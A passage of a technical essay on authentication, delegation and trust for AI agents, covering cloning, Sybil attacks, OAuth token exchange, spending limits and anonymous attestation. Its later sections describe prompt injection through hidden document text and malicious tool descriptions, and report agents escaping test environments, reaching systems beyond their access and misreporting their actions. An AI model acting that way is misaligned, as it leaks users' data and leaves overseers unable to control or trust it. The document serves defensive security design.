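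The registry becomes a point of failure, because with five-minute leases an outage would stop every agent within five minutes. If an attacker cloned the registry, each clone could issue a lease for the same name. Briongos and Soriente describe this problem in ROTE, a system in which enclaves on several machines protect other enclaves from cloning. An attacker can split the group during setup, so ROTE depends on a trusted administrator at that stage. A later system, NARRATOR, depends on a blockchain instead.

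#### Renewal from an approved node

The issuer can require a fresh attestation report each time an agent renews its certificate, as suggested earlier for nodes. The report would identify the node and its software, and include the agent's new public key. If a thief copied indexer 3 and its one-hour certificate to his own server, the copy would stop working at the next renewal, because his server isn't on the owner's list.

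With this requirement, a copy can last only on the cluster's 64 nodes rather than on any computer in the world. If the rule names node 17, a copy can last only there. But a second copy on that node, started from the same program, would produce an equally good report. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that attestation makes cloning more expensive but doesn't prevent it, since an operator can replicate the protected environment on other machines. Someone who stole a processor's attestation key could also forge the report.

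Even together, the four remedies don't distinguish two copies of an agent that share a signer on node 17. If the owner is honest, the node's operating system can count the processes and give each its own key. If tenant B doesn't trust the owner, it needs protection that the host can't alter, and SGX shows that hiding the agent's memory isn't enough.

### Snapshots, forks and migrations

Companies duplicate agents legitimately when they restore them after crashes, split them to try different approaches, or move them between machines. A control that treats all of these duplicates as theft would stop that work.

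#### A restored snapshot

Suppose node 17 saves indexer 3's memory at 10:00, when the agent's counter is at 100. By 10:30 the counter has reached 140. The agent then crashes, and node 17 restores the snapshot. The restored agent signs with 101, and the file store rejects the signature, even though only one copy of the agent exists. If the TPM had kept the counter instead, the restored agent would continue from 141 without triggering an alarm.

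A hardware counter therefore avoids the false alarm but also hides that the agent has lost half an hour of memory. The agent may then repeat an action, with a genuine credential and a new signature. For example, if the agent paid an invoice at 10:10, it may pay the same invoice again. *Chimera* gives the example of a machine in a voting system that casts a vote, returns to an earlier state and votes again.

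Encrypting saved data doesn't stop an attacker from replacing it with an earlier version. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attacker who does this to a whole disk. Every file still matches its integrity check, so the software doesn't detect the change. One remedy is to store a counter value with the saved state and compare it with a counter kept elsewhere. Keyfort, described in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), does this for enclaves on small devices. If the saved state contains 100 and the outside counter is at 140, the enclave won't load it.

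Two copies restored from the same snapshot could also generate the same new private key or request number. Programs often calculate random numbers from an internal starting value, and both copies begin with the same one. Brooker and colleagues compare cloning a machine without changing its identity to an accidental Sybil attack, which the next part of this section covers.

Microsoft's remedy is a generation number that software inside the virtual machine can read. When the number changes, the software should get fresh random data and replace its keys. The number changes when someone restores, copies or clones the machine, but not when the machine reboots, pauses or moves to another host while running. Brooker and colleagues note that the number can change even when a restored machine is the only copy, so it doesn't by itself identify a particular machine.

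#### A deliberate fork

Suppose tenant B splits indexer 3 in two to try two ways of sorting the same files. Both copies have the same memory up to the split. *How to Count AIs* asks which copy would count as the original, and what to say if each shares a different part of the original's psychology. The file store doesn't need an answer, because tenant B can retire the old name and register "indexer 3a" and "indexer 3b", with a record that both came from indexer 3. Each copy gets its own key, counter and lease.

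An unauthorised fork may look exactly like an authorised one from outside, except that nobody with authority registered it. *The Quantum State Continuity Problem* points out that each branch can have valid signatures and pass attestation. A service that accepts any agent holding indexer 3's old key will therefore miss the fork, while one that requires a registered name for each branch may catch it.

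#### A migration

When indexer 3 moves from node 17 to node 18, it has to give up its lease before it stops on node 17. Node 18 then obtains the next lease with a new key in its own TPM. If node 17 crashes before the lease is released, node 18 has to wait for it to expire, up to five minutes in the example.

The enclave on node 17 has to encrypt its state for its replacement before it stops, because node 18 can't read data saved under a key that depends on node 17's processor. If somebody later restarts the old copy, it may still be able to sign with node 17's TPM, but the file store can refuse its requests by checking the lease number.

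| Remedy | Restored snapshot | Deliberate fork | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the agent's state | False alarm | False alarm if both branches keep the old key | Continues if the key moves too; a new key starts a new count |
| One-hour credential | An old snapshot needs a new one | Both branches can use the old one until it expires | The old copy can sign until expiry |
| One active lease | Restored agent may have to wait for the old lease to expire | Second branch needs its own name | Works if node 17 releases the lease or it expires |
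| Fresh report at renewal | Passes on an approved node | Both branches pass on approved nodes | Passes if the owner has approved node 18 |

### Many identities, one operator

Copying an agent puts two agents behind one identity. A Sybil attack is the reverse, in which one party controls many identities that look independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) credits the classical account to John Douceur in 2002. Douceur's main result was that, under realistic assumptions, a large system can't prevent the attack without a central authority to vouch for identities.

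Suppose the example cluster lets agents rate a search service, and 40 independent agents rate it as poor. The service's operator then registers 60 agents and has them all rate it as excellent. Each of the 60 has its own key and a valid certificate, so authentication succeeds every time, yet one operator controls 60% of the ratings. Ramil and colleagues add that an attacker could use many agents to exhaust a service's storage or bandwidth.

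Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents make the attack faster and easier. Rigging a vote among people requires recruiting participants, whereas an agent operator only needs computing power. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites early evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Researchers identified only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per identified person. Some of the extra agents may have been legitimate, since one person can have good reasons to run many.

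#### Why one key per chip doesn't settle it

Chip makers can limit how many device identities exist by giving each chip one certified key. The example cluster has 512 accelerators, so an honest maker would certify 512 accelerator keys for it. But a chip's key doesn't limit how many agents can run on its node. If each of the cluster's 64 nodes runs 200 agents, the cluster has 12,800 agents, and all of them can truthfully claim to run on genuine hardware.

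The file store could limit each accelerator to one agent, but it would then count hardware rather than independent parties. A tenant who rented 256 accelerators would get 256 votes. The rule would also exclude legitimate agents that share a chip or use a model on someone else's server.

Counting by operator works better when someone can verify who the operators are. The cluster's owner has contracts with three tenants, so it could give each tenant one vote or a fixed share of storage, however many agents the tenant runs. On an open network, one company might register under several names. Requiring a deposit for each identity would raise the cost, but at $5 each, an attacker could still register 1,000 identities for $5,000.

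Limiting new registrations also doesn't stop an attacker who takes over existing agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an experiment by Cui and Du in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a debate and used their confident arguments to move the other agents towards the attacker's answer.

Even honest agents can give a false impression of independent agreement. If 100 indexers read the same outdated catalogue and all report that a file is missing, tenant B has one piece of evidence, not 100. Comparing their answers won't reliably reveal this because, as *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* points out, identical reports can come from independent observations, and very different reports can come from the same source. Tenant B needs to know where each agent got its information, which a certificate doesn't show.

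## Delegating an agent's authority

Suppose tenant A's analyst asks a planning agent to summarise the March reports, and the planner passes the reading to a second agent on another node. The file store then gets a request from an agent the analyst has never dealt with. A certificate can identify that agent, but the file store must also determine whose permission the agent is using and how much of it the analyst meant to pass on.

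### Delegation, impersonation and lending

An agent can use someone else's authority in three ways:

- *Delegation.* The agent acts under its own name, and its request also names the analyst. The file store can check and log both.
- *Impersonation.* An issuer gives the agent a credential in the analyst's name alone, so the agent appears to the file store as the analyst.
- *Lending.* The holder of a key signs requests for somebody else. If tenant A's planner signs for tenant C's agent, the file store receives a valid signature from the planner and no trace of tenant C.

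The first two definitions follow Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one access token for another. The standard allows an issuer to limit an impersonation token to certain actions, a short period or a single use. An agent impersonating the analyst can therefore be given less than the analyst's full access, but it doesn't appear in the file store's log, just as it doesn't with Kerberos forwarding.

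A person can bypass the issuer by giving an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future* calls this a common pattern and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable. A shop or bank that receives the password may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. This resembles impersonation, except that no issuer has approved it or set any limits.

### One task and three tokens

In the example, the planner runs on node 17 and the second agent, the reader, runs on node 30. Tenant A has an authorisation server, which issues tokens that the file store accepts. The task could proceed like this:

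1. At 10:00 the analyst logs in to the server and approves the planner's access to the reports. The server issues token 1 to the planner.
2. At 10:10 the planner asks the server for a token it can use to call the reader. It sends token 1 as the *subject token*, which shows whom the request is for, and its own credential as the *actor token*, which shows who is acting. It asks only for permission to read.
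3. The server checks both and issues token 2.
4. The planner sends the task and token 2 to the reader.
5. The reader asks the server for a token it can use at the file store. It sends token 2 as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token.
6. The server issues token 3, which names the reader as the current actor and the planner as an earlier one.
7. The reader presents token 3 to the file store.

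| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who presents it | Planner | Planner | Reader |
| Who accepts it | File store | Reader | File store |
| Subject | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Current actor | No entry | Planner | Reader |
| Earlier actor | No entry | No entry | Planner |
| Permission | Read and write reports | Read reports | Read reports |
| Valid | 10:00–11:00 | 10:10–10:40 | 10:11–10:40 |
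| Whose key it needs | Planner's | Planner's | Reader's |

Token 1 has no actor entry, but it identifies the planner in the client field, which Kasselman and colleagues use for an agent's identity.

The actor token is what makes this exchange delegation rather than impersonation. If the reader sent only token 2 in step 5, the server could issue only an impersonation token, because it would have no second party to name. The server also has to authenticate the reader. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for others. Token 2 can include a "may act" field naming the reader, so that the server refuses an exchange by any other agent.

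Under the standard, the file store decides whether to grant access using the token's main fields and the current actor. It may log the planner's name but must not use it for that decision. So if tenant A discovers that an attacker controls the planner, it has to stop the planner's tasks at the authorisation server.

### Tying each token to a key

The last row of the table comes from DPoP, the proof-of-possession scheme described at the start. Token 3 contains a hash of the reader's public key, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the matching private key.

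For each request, an agent signs a proof that includes a hash of the token. The hash matters when one agent works for several people. Suppose the planner holds tokens from two analysts, both tied to its key. Without the hash, an attacker could attach a proof made for the first analyst's token to the second analyst's token and reach different files.

The proof covers the HTTP method and the URL, but not the URL's query string or the message body. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to protect those. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could therefore change the report number in a request without invalidating the proof.

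The protection may also fail at an older service. Fett and colleagues expect that a service built only for bearer tokens would ignore the key hash and accept token 3 from anyone who has it. They require a service that supports both bearer and key-bound tokens to reject a key-bound token presented without a proof, but a service that hasn't been updated won't apply that rule.

### Transaction tokens inside a service

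The file store may consist of several programs, such as a front end, an index and a storage service. If the front end forwarded token 3 to the others, a copy might end up in a log or crash report. Token 3 is valid for any report until 10:40, so each copy would be worth stealing, particularly if one of the internal programs didn't check DPoP proofs.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the front end exchange token 3 for a transaction token, which records the details of one request, where it came from and a unique identifier. The internal programs can pass this token along, but it doesn't work as an access token or for any other request, including the same request with changed details. For example, a thief couldn't use a token for "read report 12" to read report 13, or use a token for a payment to increase the amount. If the storage service needs help from an outside service, it can exchange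 the transaction token for a new access token.

### Crossing between organisations

Tenant B's search agent accepts only tokens from tenant B's own authorisation server. Kasselman and colleagues describe how tenant A's planner could get one:

1. The planner sends its current token to tenant A's server and asks for a grant addressed to tenant B's server.
2. Tenant A's server signs the grant.
3. The planner presents the grant to tenant B's server.
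4. Tenant B's server checks the signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token for the search agent.

For this to work, tenant B must already accept the signing key of tenant A's server. Tenant B then relies entirely on tenant A to identify the analyst, and a dishonest tenant A could name an analyst who doesn't exist. Tenant B can protect itself by limiting what all of tenant A's users combined may do.

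If both companies trust the same login provider, the planner can use a signed statement of the analyst's login, so she doesn't have to log in again. Ganesan points out that this version depends on the user's login session and includes no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on. Tenant B would have to ask for that evidence separately.

### The narrowing rule

An agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. Let S, A and T stand for the services, actions and times that a grant covers. A child grant c may come from a parent grant p only if:

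- S(c) ⊆ S(p)
- A(c) ⊆ A(p)
- T(c) ⊆ T(p)

Suppose the analyst lets the planner read at the file store and delete at a scratch store, which holds temporary copies, from 10:00 to 11:00. The planner then proposes a grant for the reader:

| Proposed grant | Services | Actions | Time | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read at the file store, 10:10–10:40 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Accept |
| Read at the file store, 10:30–11:30 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Refuse, because it runs 30 minutes past the parent |
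| Read and delete at the file store, 10:10–10:40 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Refuse, because the planner can't delete there |

The last proposal passes all three tests because the planner does have access to the file store and may delete things somewhere. This could easily happen in practice, since under Jones and colleagues' standard, a request that lists several services and several permissions asks for every combination of them. The check has to compare pairs. If R is the set of permitted pairs of service and action:

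- R(p) = {(file store, read), (scratch store, delete)}
- R(c) = {(file store, read), (file store, delete)}

R(c) isn't a subset of R(p), so the server refuses the grant. If every step in a chain of any length passes this test, the last agent can have no more authority than the analyst granted.

Token exchange doesn't by itself force an agent to narrow the authority it delegates. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting what a token covers but leave the decision to the authorisation server. Ganesan's design makes narrowing compulsory. It also requires that the parent grant allow sub-delegation, that the child's key have at least the same minimum level of hardware protection, and that every agent in the chain have an attested key.

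The rule compares grants with each other, so it won't catch a person granting an agent access it should never have. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that applies the limit Thakker recommends, where an agent may do only what both it and its user are allowed to do. If a user may read engineering and personnel files, and the agent may read engineering and finance files, the agent can read only engineering files when acting for that user. A newly installed agent has no access until an administrator adds a policy for it.

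### Mandates that a person signs

With token exchange, the file store trusts the authorisation server's claim that the analyst approved the task, so an attacker who controlled that server could invent an approval. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, which keeps agents' keys in secure hardware, instead has the analyst sign a *mandate* that the file store can check.

The mandate identifies the agent's key by its hash. It lists the services and actions the analyst allows, the actions that need her fresh approval, the minimum level of key protection and an expiry time, and it states whether the agent may delegate. She approves it like this:

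1. The authenticator creates a key for the planner to use at the file store and shows the analyst a draft mandate in plain language.
2. She signs it with her passkey. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website, but here the challenge is a hash of the mandate, so existing passkeys work unchanged.
3. The file store checks her signature, the mandate and the evidence about the planner's key. It links the key to her account as a credential that she can revoke separately.
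4. Each later request from the planner includes the mandate's hash, and the file store checks that the mandate allows the requested action.

When an action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the analyst's phone. Her signature covers that exact request, so the planner can't reuse it for another.

The passkey receives only a hash, so it can't show her what the mandate contains. She depends on the authenticator to display the same text she is signing, and if someone has tampered with the display, she could delegate far more authority than she meant to.

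The user may also stop reading the prompts. NIST compares frequent agent approvals with attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim taps "allow". Ganesan limits prompts to the actions listed in the mandate but says user studies are needed to show whether people review them carefully. A prompt inside the agent's own window provides even less protection. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept such a prompt as authorisation unless the authorisation server turns it into a grant that services can check.

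Ganesan builds on *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025). By his account, that paper extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, so that a person can give an agent limited authority that services can authenticate. He keeps its model of delegation and adds hardware keys, attestation and service addresses that the model can't choose. His design gives a service stronger evidence, but it is further from the login systems that companies already run, and nobody has built the full system.

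### Single use and shared spending limits

A mandate can say that an agent may spend up to $5,000, but several agents working in parallel may all draw on the same limit. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a control for this, mainly for payments. The agent may propose a payment but never has the authority to make it. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The system hashes its details, including the payee, bank account, amount, currency and expiry time.
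2. It checks that the agent's authority is current and covers this payment.
3. It reserves the amount against the agent's limit.
4. It issues a credential that is good for this payment only and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. A program at the point of payment, the adapter, recalculates the hash from the actual instruction. If the two hashes match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

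If an attacker changes the bank account after approval, the hash changes and the adapter refuses the payment. A copied credential is of little use because it is tied to the agent's session key and works only once.

Step 3 prevents parallel agents from overspending. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, two $4,000 proposals arrive at once when $5,000 is left for the month. If the system checked each against the balance before recording either, both would pass, and the agents would spend $8,000. The proposed system checks and reserves in one indivisible step:

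- available = limit − spent − reserved
- if amount ≤ available, add the amount to reserved; otherwise refuse

The first proposal leaves $1,000 available, so the system refuses the second. The same control would stop the cloned purchasing agents described earlier from each spending $1,000, as long as the host couldn't also clone the reservation system.

A payment above the agent's limit needs approval from people authorized to make it. Their approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's standing limit.

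The reservation step is the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on the rest. The single-use credential works well for payments and deletions, where one mistake can do serious damage, but less well for bulk reading, since an agent would need 40,000 credentials to open 40,000 files.

Parallel agents must all use one reservation system, so an outage would stop them all. A hijacked agent could also reserve the whole budget without spending it, making it unavailable until the reservations expired. Existing payment networks don't generally accept these credentials, so the protection depends on the adapter. An agent that could reach the bank without the adapter would bypass the protection.

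Blackburn and colleagues run ChainIT, the company that offers the system, and their paper describes a design and reports no test results. They acknowledge that the system doesn't stop an authorised person from being tricked into approving a false invoice, or an attacker from using a legitimate agent that still has access to its key.

### Four hard cases

#### The analyst's permission ends during the task

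Suppose tenant A revokes token 1 at 10:15. The reader still has token 3, which lasts until 10:40, so it could keep reading for another 25 minutes. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event, with no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking a parent token doesn't automatically revoke its children.

The delay could be much longer than 25 minutes. The standard lets the server issue a refresh token for work that must continue after the original credential stops working, and an agent uses this token to get new access tokens. If the reader had a refresh token, it could keep its access indefinitely unless someone revoked that token as well.

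To make revocation cascade, the authorisation server has to record which grant each token came from and apply this test:

- valid(g) = g has not expired, nobody has revoked g, and valid(parent of g)

The test stops at the analyst's original grant, which has no parent. The file store could ask the server for the result before serving each request. This would catch the revocation at once but make the file store dependent on the server. It could instead subscribe to revocation notices. Kasselman and colleagues require a service that receives one to stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay. Short-lived tokens limit the damage if a notice goes missing. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, the new token lasts a minute.

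Stopping an agent immediately can also cause harm. If the agent is moving files and has deleted half of the originals, tenant A may prefer to let it finish or have another program restore the deleted files.

#### The second agent runs on an unapproved node

Suppose the reader starts on the rogue 65th server. If the authorisation server accepts an API key as the reader's credential, it will issue token 3, because the key doesn't show where the reader is running. The authorisation server should instead require a certificate that the owner issues only to programs on approved nodes.

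Ganesan's rule that every agent must have an attested key isn't enough, because a rogue server may contain a genuine TPM. The authorisation server still has to check the owner's list of nodes.

Neither check helps if the planner reads the reports itself and sends the text to the rogue server. The reader then needs no token, and the file store logs only the planner's legitimate request. Preventing this requires limiting where the planner can send data, for example with a network rule that blocks connections to unlisted machines.

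#### Ten agents each spend the full limit

Suppose the planner may spend $1,000 and creates ten sub-agents, each with a limit of $1,000. Every child limit passes the narrowing rule, because $1,000 is no more than $1,000. Together the sub-agents could spend $10,000. Services, actions and times don't get used up, so comparing each child with its parent is enough. Money does, so for a parent budget b and child budgets b₁ to bₙ, the rule has to cover the total:

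- b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b

The planner could give each of the ten sub-agents $100. Each could then enforce its own limit without contacting the others, but one that needed $150 would have to stop even if the others had spent nothing. A shared reservation system allows the $150 purchase but needs a connection for every purchase. Tenant A could combine the two by giving each sub-agent $50 and keeping $500 in a shared reserve.

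The same problem affects limits on the number of files an agent may delete or the computing time it may use.

#### A service drops the record

Suppose the reader agent uses a search service that calls the file store with the service's own certificate and doesn't identify the analyst or either agent in the request. The file store then applies the search service's permissions, which may cover every tenant's files. The reader agent could get a file that the analyst isn't allowed to open, and the file store would log only the search service as the requester.

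The cause may simply be incompatible software. The draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent actors across several common kinds of token. Red Hat's demonstration, for example, names the agent as the subject and the user as the actor, the reverse of Jones and colleagues' examples. A file store that expected the usual order would mistake the agent for the person who gave permission.

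The file store can refuse requests from the search service unless they include a token naming a user. The authorisation server can refuse token exchange requests that lack an actor token, so that the search service can't obtain an impersonation token by leaving itself out. Because the server signs the list of actors, any change the search service makes to it can be detected.

Some services don't support these tokens. Red Hat mentions cloud storage, code repositories and chat services, which have their own login methods, so the record has to be kept elsewhere. Ganesan's authenticator signs a log entry for every action it approves or refuses, and each entry includes a hash of the one before. Every signed request carries the latest hash, so services that support his design hold evidence that would expose later changes to the log. An investigator could use the log to connect the agent's request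 with the search service's, but the file store couldn't use it to refuse access at the time.

### Why signatures can't prevent lending

Suppose tenant A agrees to let tenant C's agent use the access that tenant A's planner has. Tenant C's agent tells the planner which file it wants. The planner requests the file under its own name, signs the file store's challenge and sends the contents to tenant C.

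The file store receives the same messages it would receive if the planner were requesting the file for itself, so any test that accepts the planner's own request must also accept one it makes on another party's behalf. A longer key or a fresh challenge doesn't change this, and neither does tying the signature to the connection, because the planner is at the other end.

Attestation can help if the approved program accepts tasks only from the analyst. The planner's report would then show that its software refuses tenant C's requests. But the analyst could still ask for the file herself and pass it to tenant C.

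Keeping the planner's key in hardware makes lending it slower, but also safer for the lender. If the key were in a file, tenant A could lend it only by giving tenant C a copy, which tenant C could keep and use for anything the key allowed. With the key locked in a chip, tenant A can provide signatures one at a time and stop whenever it likes.

Several measures make lending more expensive or less useful:

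| Measure | What it costs the lender | What the lender can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A key that can't leave its chip | Has to answer every request for the borrower | Automate the answers |
| An unpredictable challenge from the service | Can't sign a supply of proofs in advance | Sign each one as the borrower needs it |
| Narrow, short grants | Has less to lend | Lend what remains |
| A shared spending limit | Uses up its own budget | Charge the borrower for it |
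| A person's approval for each risky action | Has to find someone willing to approve | Approve it personally |
| A contract that makes the key's owner liable for its use | Pays for any damage the borrower causes | Lend to someone it trusts |

The second measure is the server-chosen value that DPoP can use against proofs dated in the future. Without it, a lender could hand over a one-hour token with an hour's worth of proofs and then go offline. The lender couldn't prepare proofs for later tokens, because each proof contains a hash of its token and so can't be made before the token exists.

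Contracts are most effective against deliberate lending between companies, because they give tenant A a reason to refuse. Much other lending is a shortcut, as when an employee gives an agent her password to avoid setting up a proper grant. NIST expects this to continue with consumer agents unless the secure method is also easy. If the analyst could authorise the planner in a few seconds, she would have less reason to share her password with it.

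## What a valid credential does not establish

Suppose nobody has stolen, copied or lent indexer 3's key. The file store is dealing with tenant B's real agent, on an approved node, and the agent has permission to do what it asks. Granting the request could still be a mistake. The full argument from authentication to trust is:

1. The request comes from indexer 3, tenant B's agent.
2. Indexer 3 is trying to do what tenant B wants.
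3. Nothing it has read has redirected it.
4. If it causes harm, someone will answer for it.
5. So the file store may trust the request.

A valid signature supports only the first line. A service that treats a certificate as sufficient is assuming the next three.

### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

An agent can fail the second premise on its own. A working group of the OpenID Foundation, a login-standards body, warns in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) that agents may pursue goals at odds with the user's even when nobody has tampered with them. NVIDIA (2026) summarises AI developers' recent reports of agents breaking out of test environments and reaching systems they should not have had access to. Some of the agents misreported what they had done. NVIDIA attributes these incidents to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous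 instructions, not any single new capability.

In the example cluster, an analyst might ask the indexer to free disk space, and the indexer might delete the only backups, which it has permission to delete. Every signature would be valid, and the log would correctly identify the indexer as the agent that deleted them.

Identity can provide indirect evidence about behaviour, because a lasting name lets a service keep a record of an agent's actions. If indexer 3 has completed 10,000 tasks without a harmful action, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That assumes the next tasks resemble the earlier ones and the model hasn't changed. Even at that rate, a thousand copies each doing 100 tasks a day could cause up to 30 harmful actions a day.

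### Prompt injection

The third premise fails when text that an agent reads changes what the agent does. Developers can label documents and train the model to treat them as information, but the model still receives instructions and documents as one stream of text. Nothing enforces the separation between them the way hardware stops one program from writing to another's memory.

Suppose the indexer has permission to read tenant B's files and to post summaries on a page that suppliers can see. A supplier's document contains hidden text that causes the model to include a confidential price list in its next summary. The indexer then makes two requests:

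| Request | Is the agent genuine? | Does it have permission? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price list | Yes | Yes | The file store returns it |
| Post the summary | Yes | Yes | Suppliers can read the prices |

The attacker never needed a credential, and neither service had grounds to refuse the agent on identity alone.

A malicious tool description can also steer an agent, because agents read these descriptions to decide which tool to use. The OpenID Foundation describes tools that behave harmlessly at first and later change to extract data. It recommends that tool providers sign their descriptions, which would expose a forgery by an outsider but wouldn't help if the provider itself were malicious. Tenant B could record a hash of each description it approved and reject any later change, but the provider could still change what the tool does without changing its description.

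### Five credential incidents

Ganesan's five incidents show how often these failures involve identity at all. The table sorts them by cause:

| Incident | Was identity missing? | Was authority too broad? | Did text misdirect a genuine agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, 2025 | Not the main cause | Yes. One token covered every repository the user could reach | Yes, through a post in a public repository |
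| Comment and Control, 2026 | Not the main cause | Yes. Secrets were available throughout the agents' environment | Yes, through the title of a proposed code change |
| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Not the main cause | Partly. Some agents escaped limits on where they could write | Partly. Repository settings also switched off safeguards directly |
| Nx "s1ngularity", 2025 | Yes. Stolen tokens and keys worked for whoever held them | The damage depended on each credential | Not at first, though the malware told installed AI tools to search for secrets |
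| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | Yes. Stolen publishing tokens worked from any machine | Yes. The tokens were long-lived and could publish packages | No |

In the last two cases, malicious code stole credentials that services then accepted from the thief. Locking the key in hardware directly addresses such theft. In the first three cases, stronger authentication would mostly have confirmed that the service was dealing with the right agent.

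The count of two against three doesn't measure how common each kind of incident is, because Ganesan chose incidents that illustrate different mechanisms. His evidence also varies. He relies on security companies' analyses for three of the incidents, a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) for Comment and Control, and a news article for the coding-agent exploits. Invariant Labs, which reported the GitHub MCP attack, demonstrated it on repositories the company had set up itself, so the report shows that the attack was possible but doesn't document a loss to a real victim.

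Some of Ganesan's untested judgements about what the Agent Authenticator would have stopped depend on generous assumptions:

- *Nx.* He expects the design to block the theft because there would be no credentials on disk. That requires every service the developer uses to support it. For services that don't, the design falls back on ordinary tokens held by a broker.
- *Shai-Hulud.* He expects a person's approval for each publication to block the worm. But a worm could add itself to an update that the developer already meant to publish. The approval request would describe a publication the developer was expecting.
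- *GitHub MCP.* He expects the damage to be contained, because the agent could use only the repositories its user had named. If the task needed a private repository and a public one, the agent could still copy text from one to the other, and Ganesan accepts that misuse of this kind remains possible.

### Who answers for the agent

A certificate can name tenant B without making tenant B liable. Liability requires a contract or a law, and a company that exists and can pay. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that most organisations can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They also point out that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved. In that case, a complete log may identify every permission without settling whether the analyst, the administrator who wrote the rules or the company that made the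 model is to blame.

A valid human login does not establish that a human acted. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group report that insurance companies have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If such an agent wrongly rejects a claim, the records name an employee who may never have looked at it. These are practitioners' accounts, not survey results, so they don't show how common the practice is.

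### A lasting identifier is also a tracking number

If an agent on a person's laptop uses the same hardware-backed certificate at a clinic, a bank and a job agency, the three can link her appointments, finances and job search by comparing records, even if she uses a different name at each.

Using a separate key for each service removes the most obvious way to link a device's activity across services. But each service also requires evidence that the key is in real hardware, and that evidence may lead back to a single device certificate. Ganesan's design replaces the maker's detailed evidence with a general protection level, which he considers only a partial solution. Alternatively, an intermediary can check the device certificate and issue a new certificate for each service that doesn't name the device, though the intermediary can still link all of these certificates.

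Group signatures remove the need for that intermediary. Many devices have different private keys, but one public key checks signatures from all of them, so a valid signature shows only that some member of the group made it. In many such schemes, a manager can identify the signer. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen designed for TPMs, has no manager with that power. It works like this:

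1. The TPM generates a secret number, f, that never leaves it.
2. An issuer checks that the TPM is genuine and signs a disguised form of f. The result is a membership credential, and the issuer never learns f.
3. When a service sends a challenge, the device disguises the credential afresh. It signs the challenge with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is "I hold a membership credential for a secret that I know".
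4. The service checks the proof against the group's public key.

The device may also have to supply a pseudonym, N, calculated from the service's name:

- N = H(service name)^f

The calculation uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out f from N. The clinic gets the same N on every visit, so it can recognise a returning device. The bank gets a different N, and the clinic and the bank can't tell that both values came from the same laptop. If a device uses a random value in place of the service name, even its visits to a single service can't be linked.

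#### Excluding one bad device

With an ordinary device certificate, the issuer can revoke a serial number. DAA signatures don't contain one, so exclusion depends on what the service knows:

| What the service knows | How it can exclude the device | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The secret f, because someone extracted and published it | Calculate the N that f would produce and reject any match | Little, once the secret is on every service's list |
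| A fixed pseudonym that misbehaved | Block that N | The device can continue at other services |
| Only one bad signature, with a random value | Require each later signer to prove that it didn't make that signature | The device is excluded, but every honest device has to do extra work |

Intel's version of the scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, offered the third method. Each time a device signs, it has to produce an extra proof for every bad signature on a list. If the list has 1,000 signatures and each proof takes a hypothetical 2 milliseconds, that adds two seconds to a login.

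A thief who extracts f and keeps it secret is harder to catch, and a relay is harder to trace, because verifiers can't look for one device identity at two sites. Services can limit the damage by adding the date to the service name in the formula. Each device then has one pseudonym per service per day, so a service can limit each device to, for example, 100 requests a day, but a block on a pseudonym works only until midnight.

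Anonymity also removes the long record that might have given a service some confidence in an agent. The example cluster's owner needs to know exactly which server it is admitting, so it should not use DAA to admit nodes. DAA suits a person's agent better, provided her network address or account name doesn't identify her anyway.

### Who controls the root

When a service requires hardware-backed identity, whoever runs the root certificate authority can influence who takes part. That authority could refuse to certify a competitor's chips. A government could order it to exclude a company or a country, or to certify a device that isn't genuine. An excluded party might be unable to log in even if its hardware is secure.

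| Arrangement | Who can exclude a device | What one stolen or compelled signing key can do |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's root | That vendor | Admit false devices everywhere |
| Several vendors, any one of which is enough | Every vendor that could vouch for the device would have to refuse | Admit false devices everywhere |
| Several vendors, all of which must sign | Any one of them | Nothing without the other signatures |
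| A public register alongside makers' certificates | The maker, or whoever sets the register's rules | Admit false devices, but their entries are visible |

Adding vendors who sign credentials can reduce either their power to exclude rivals or the risk from stolen keys, but not both. If any one signature is enough, a rival can get in more easily, but so can anyone who steals the least secure vendor's key. If every vendor must sign, an attacker has to steal all the keys, but each vendor can veto a rival.

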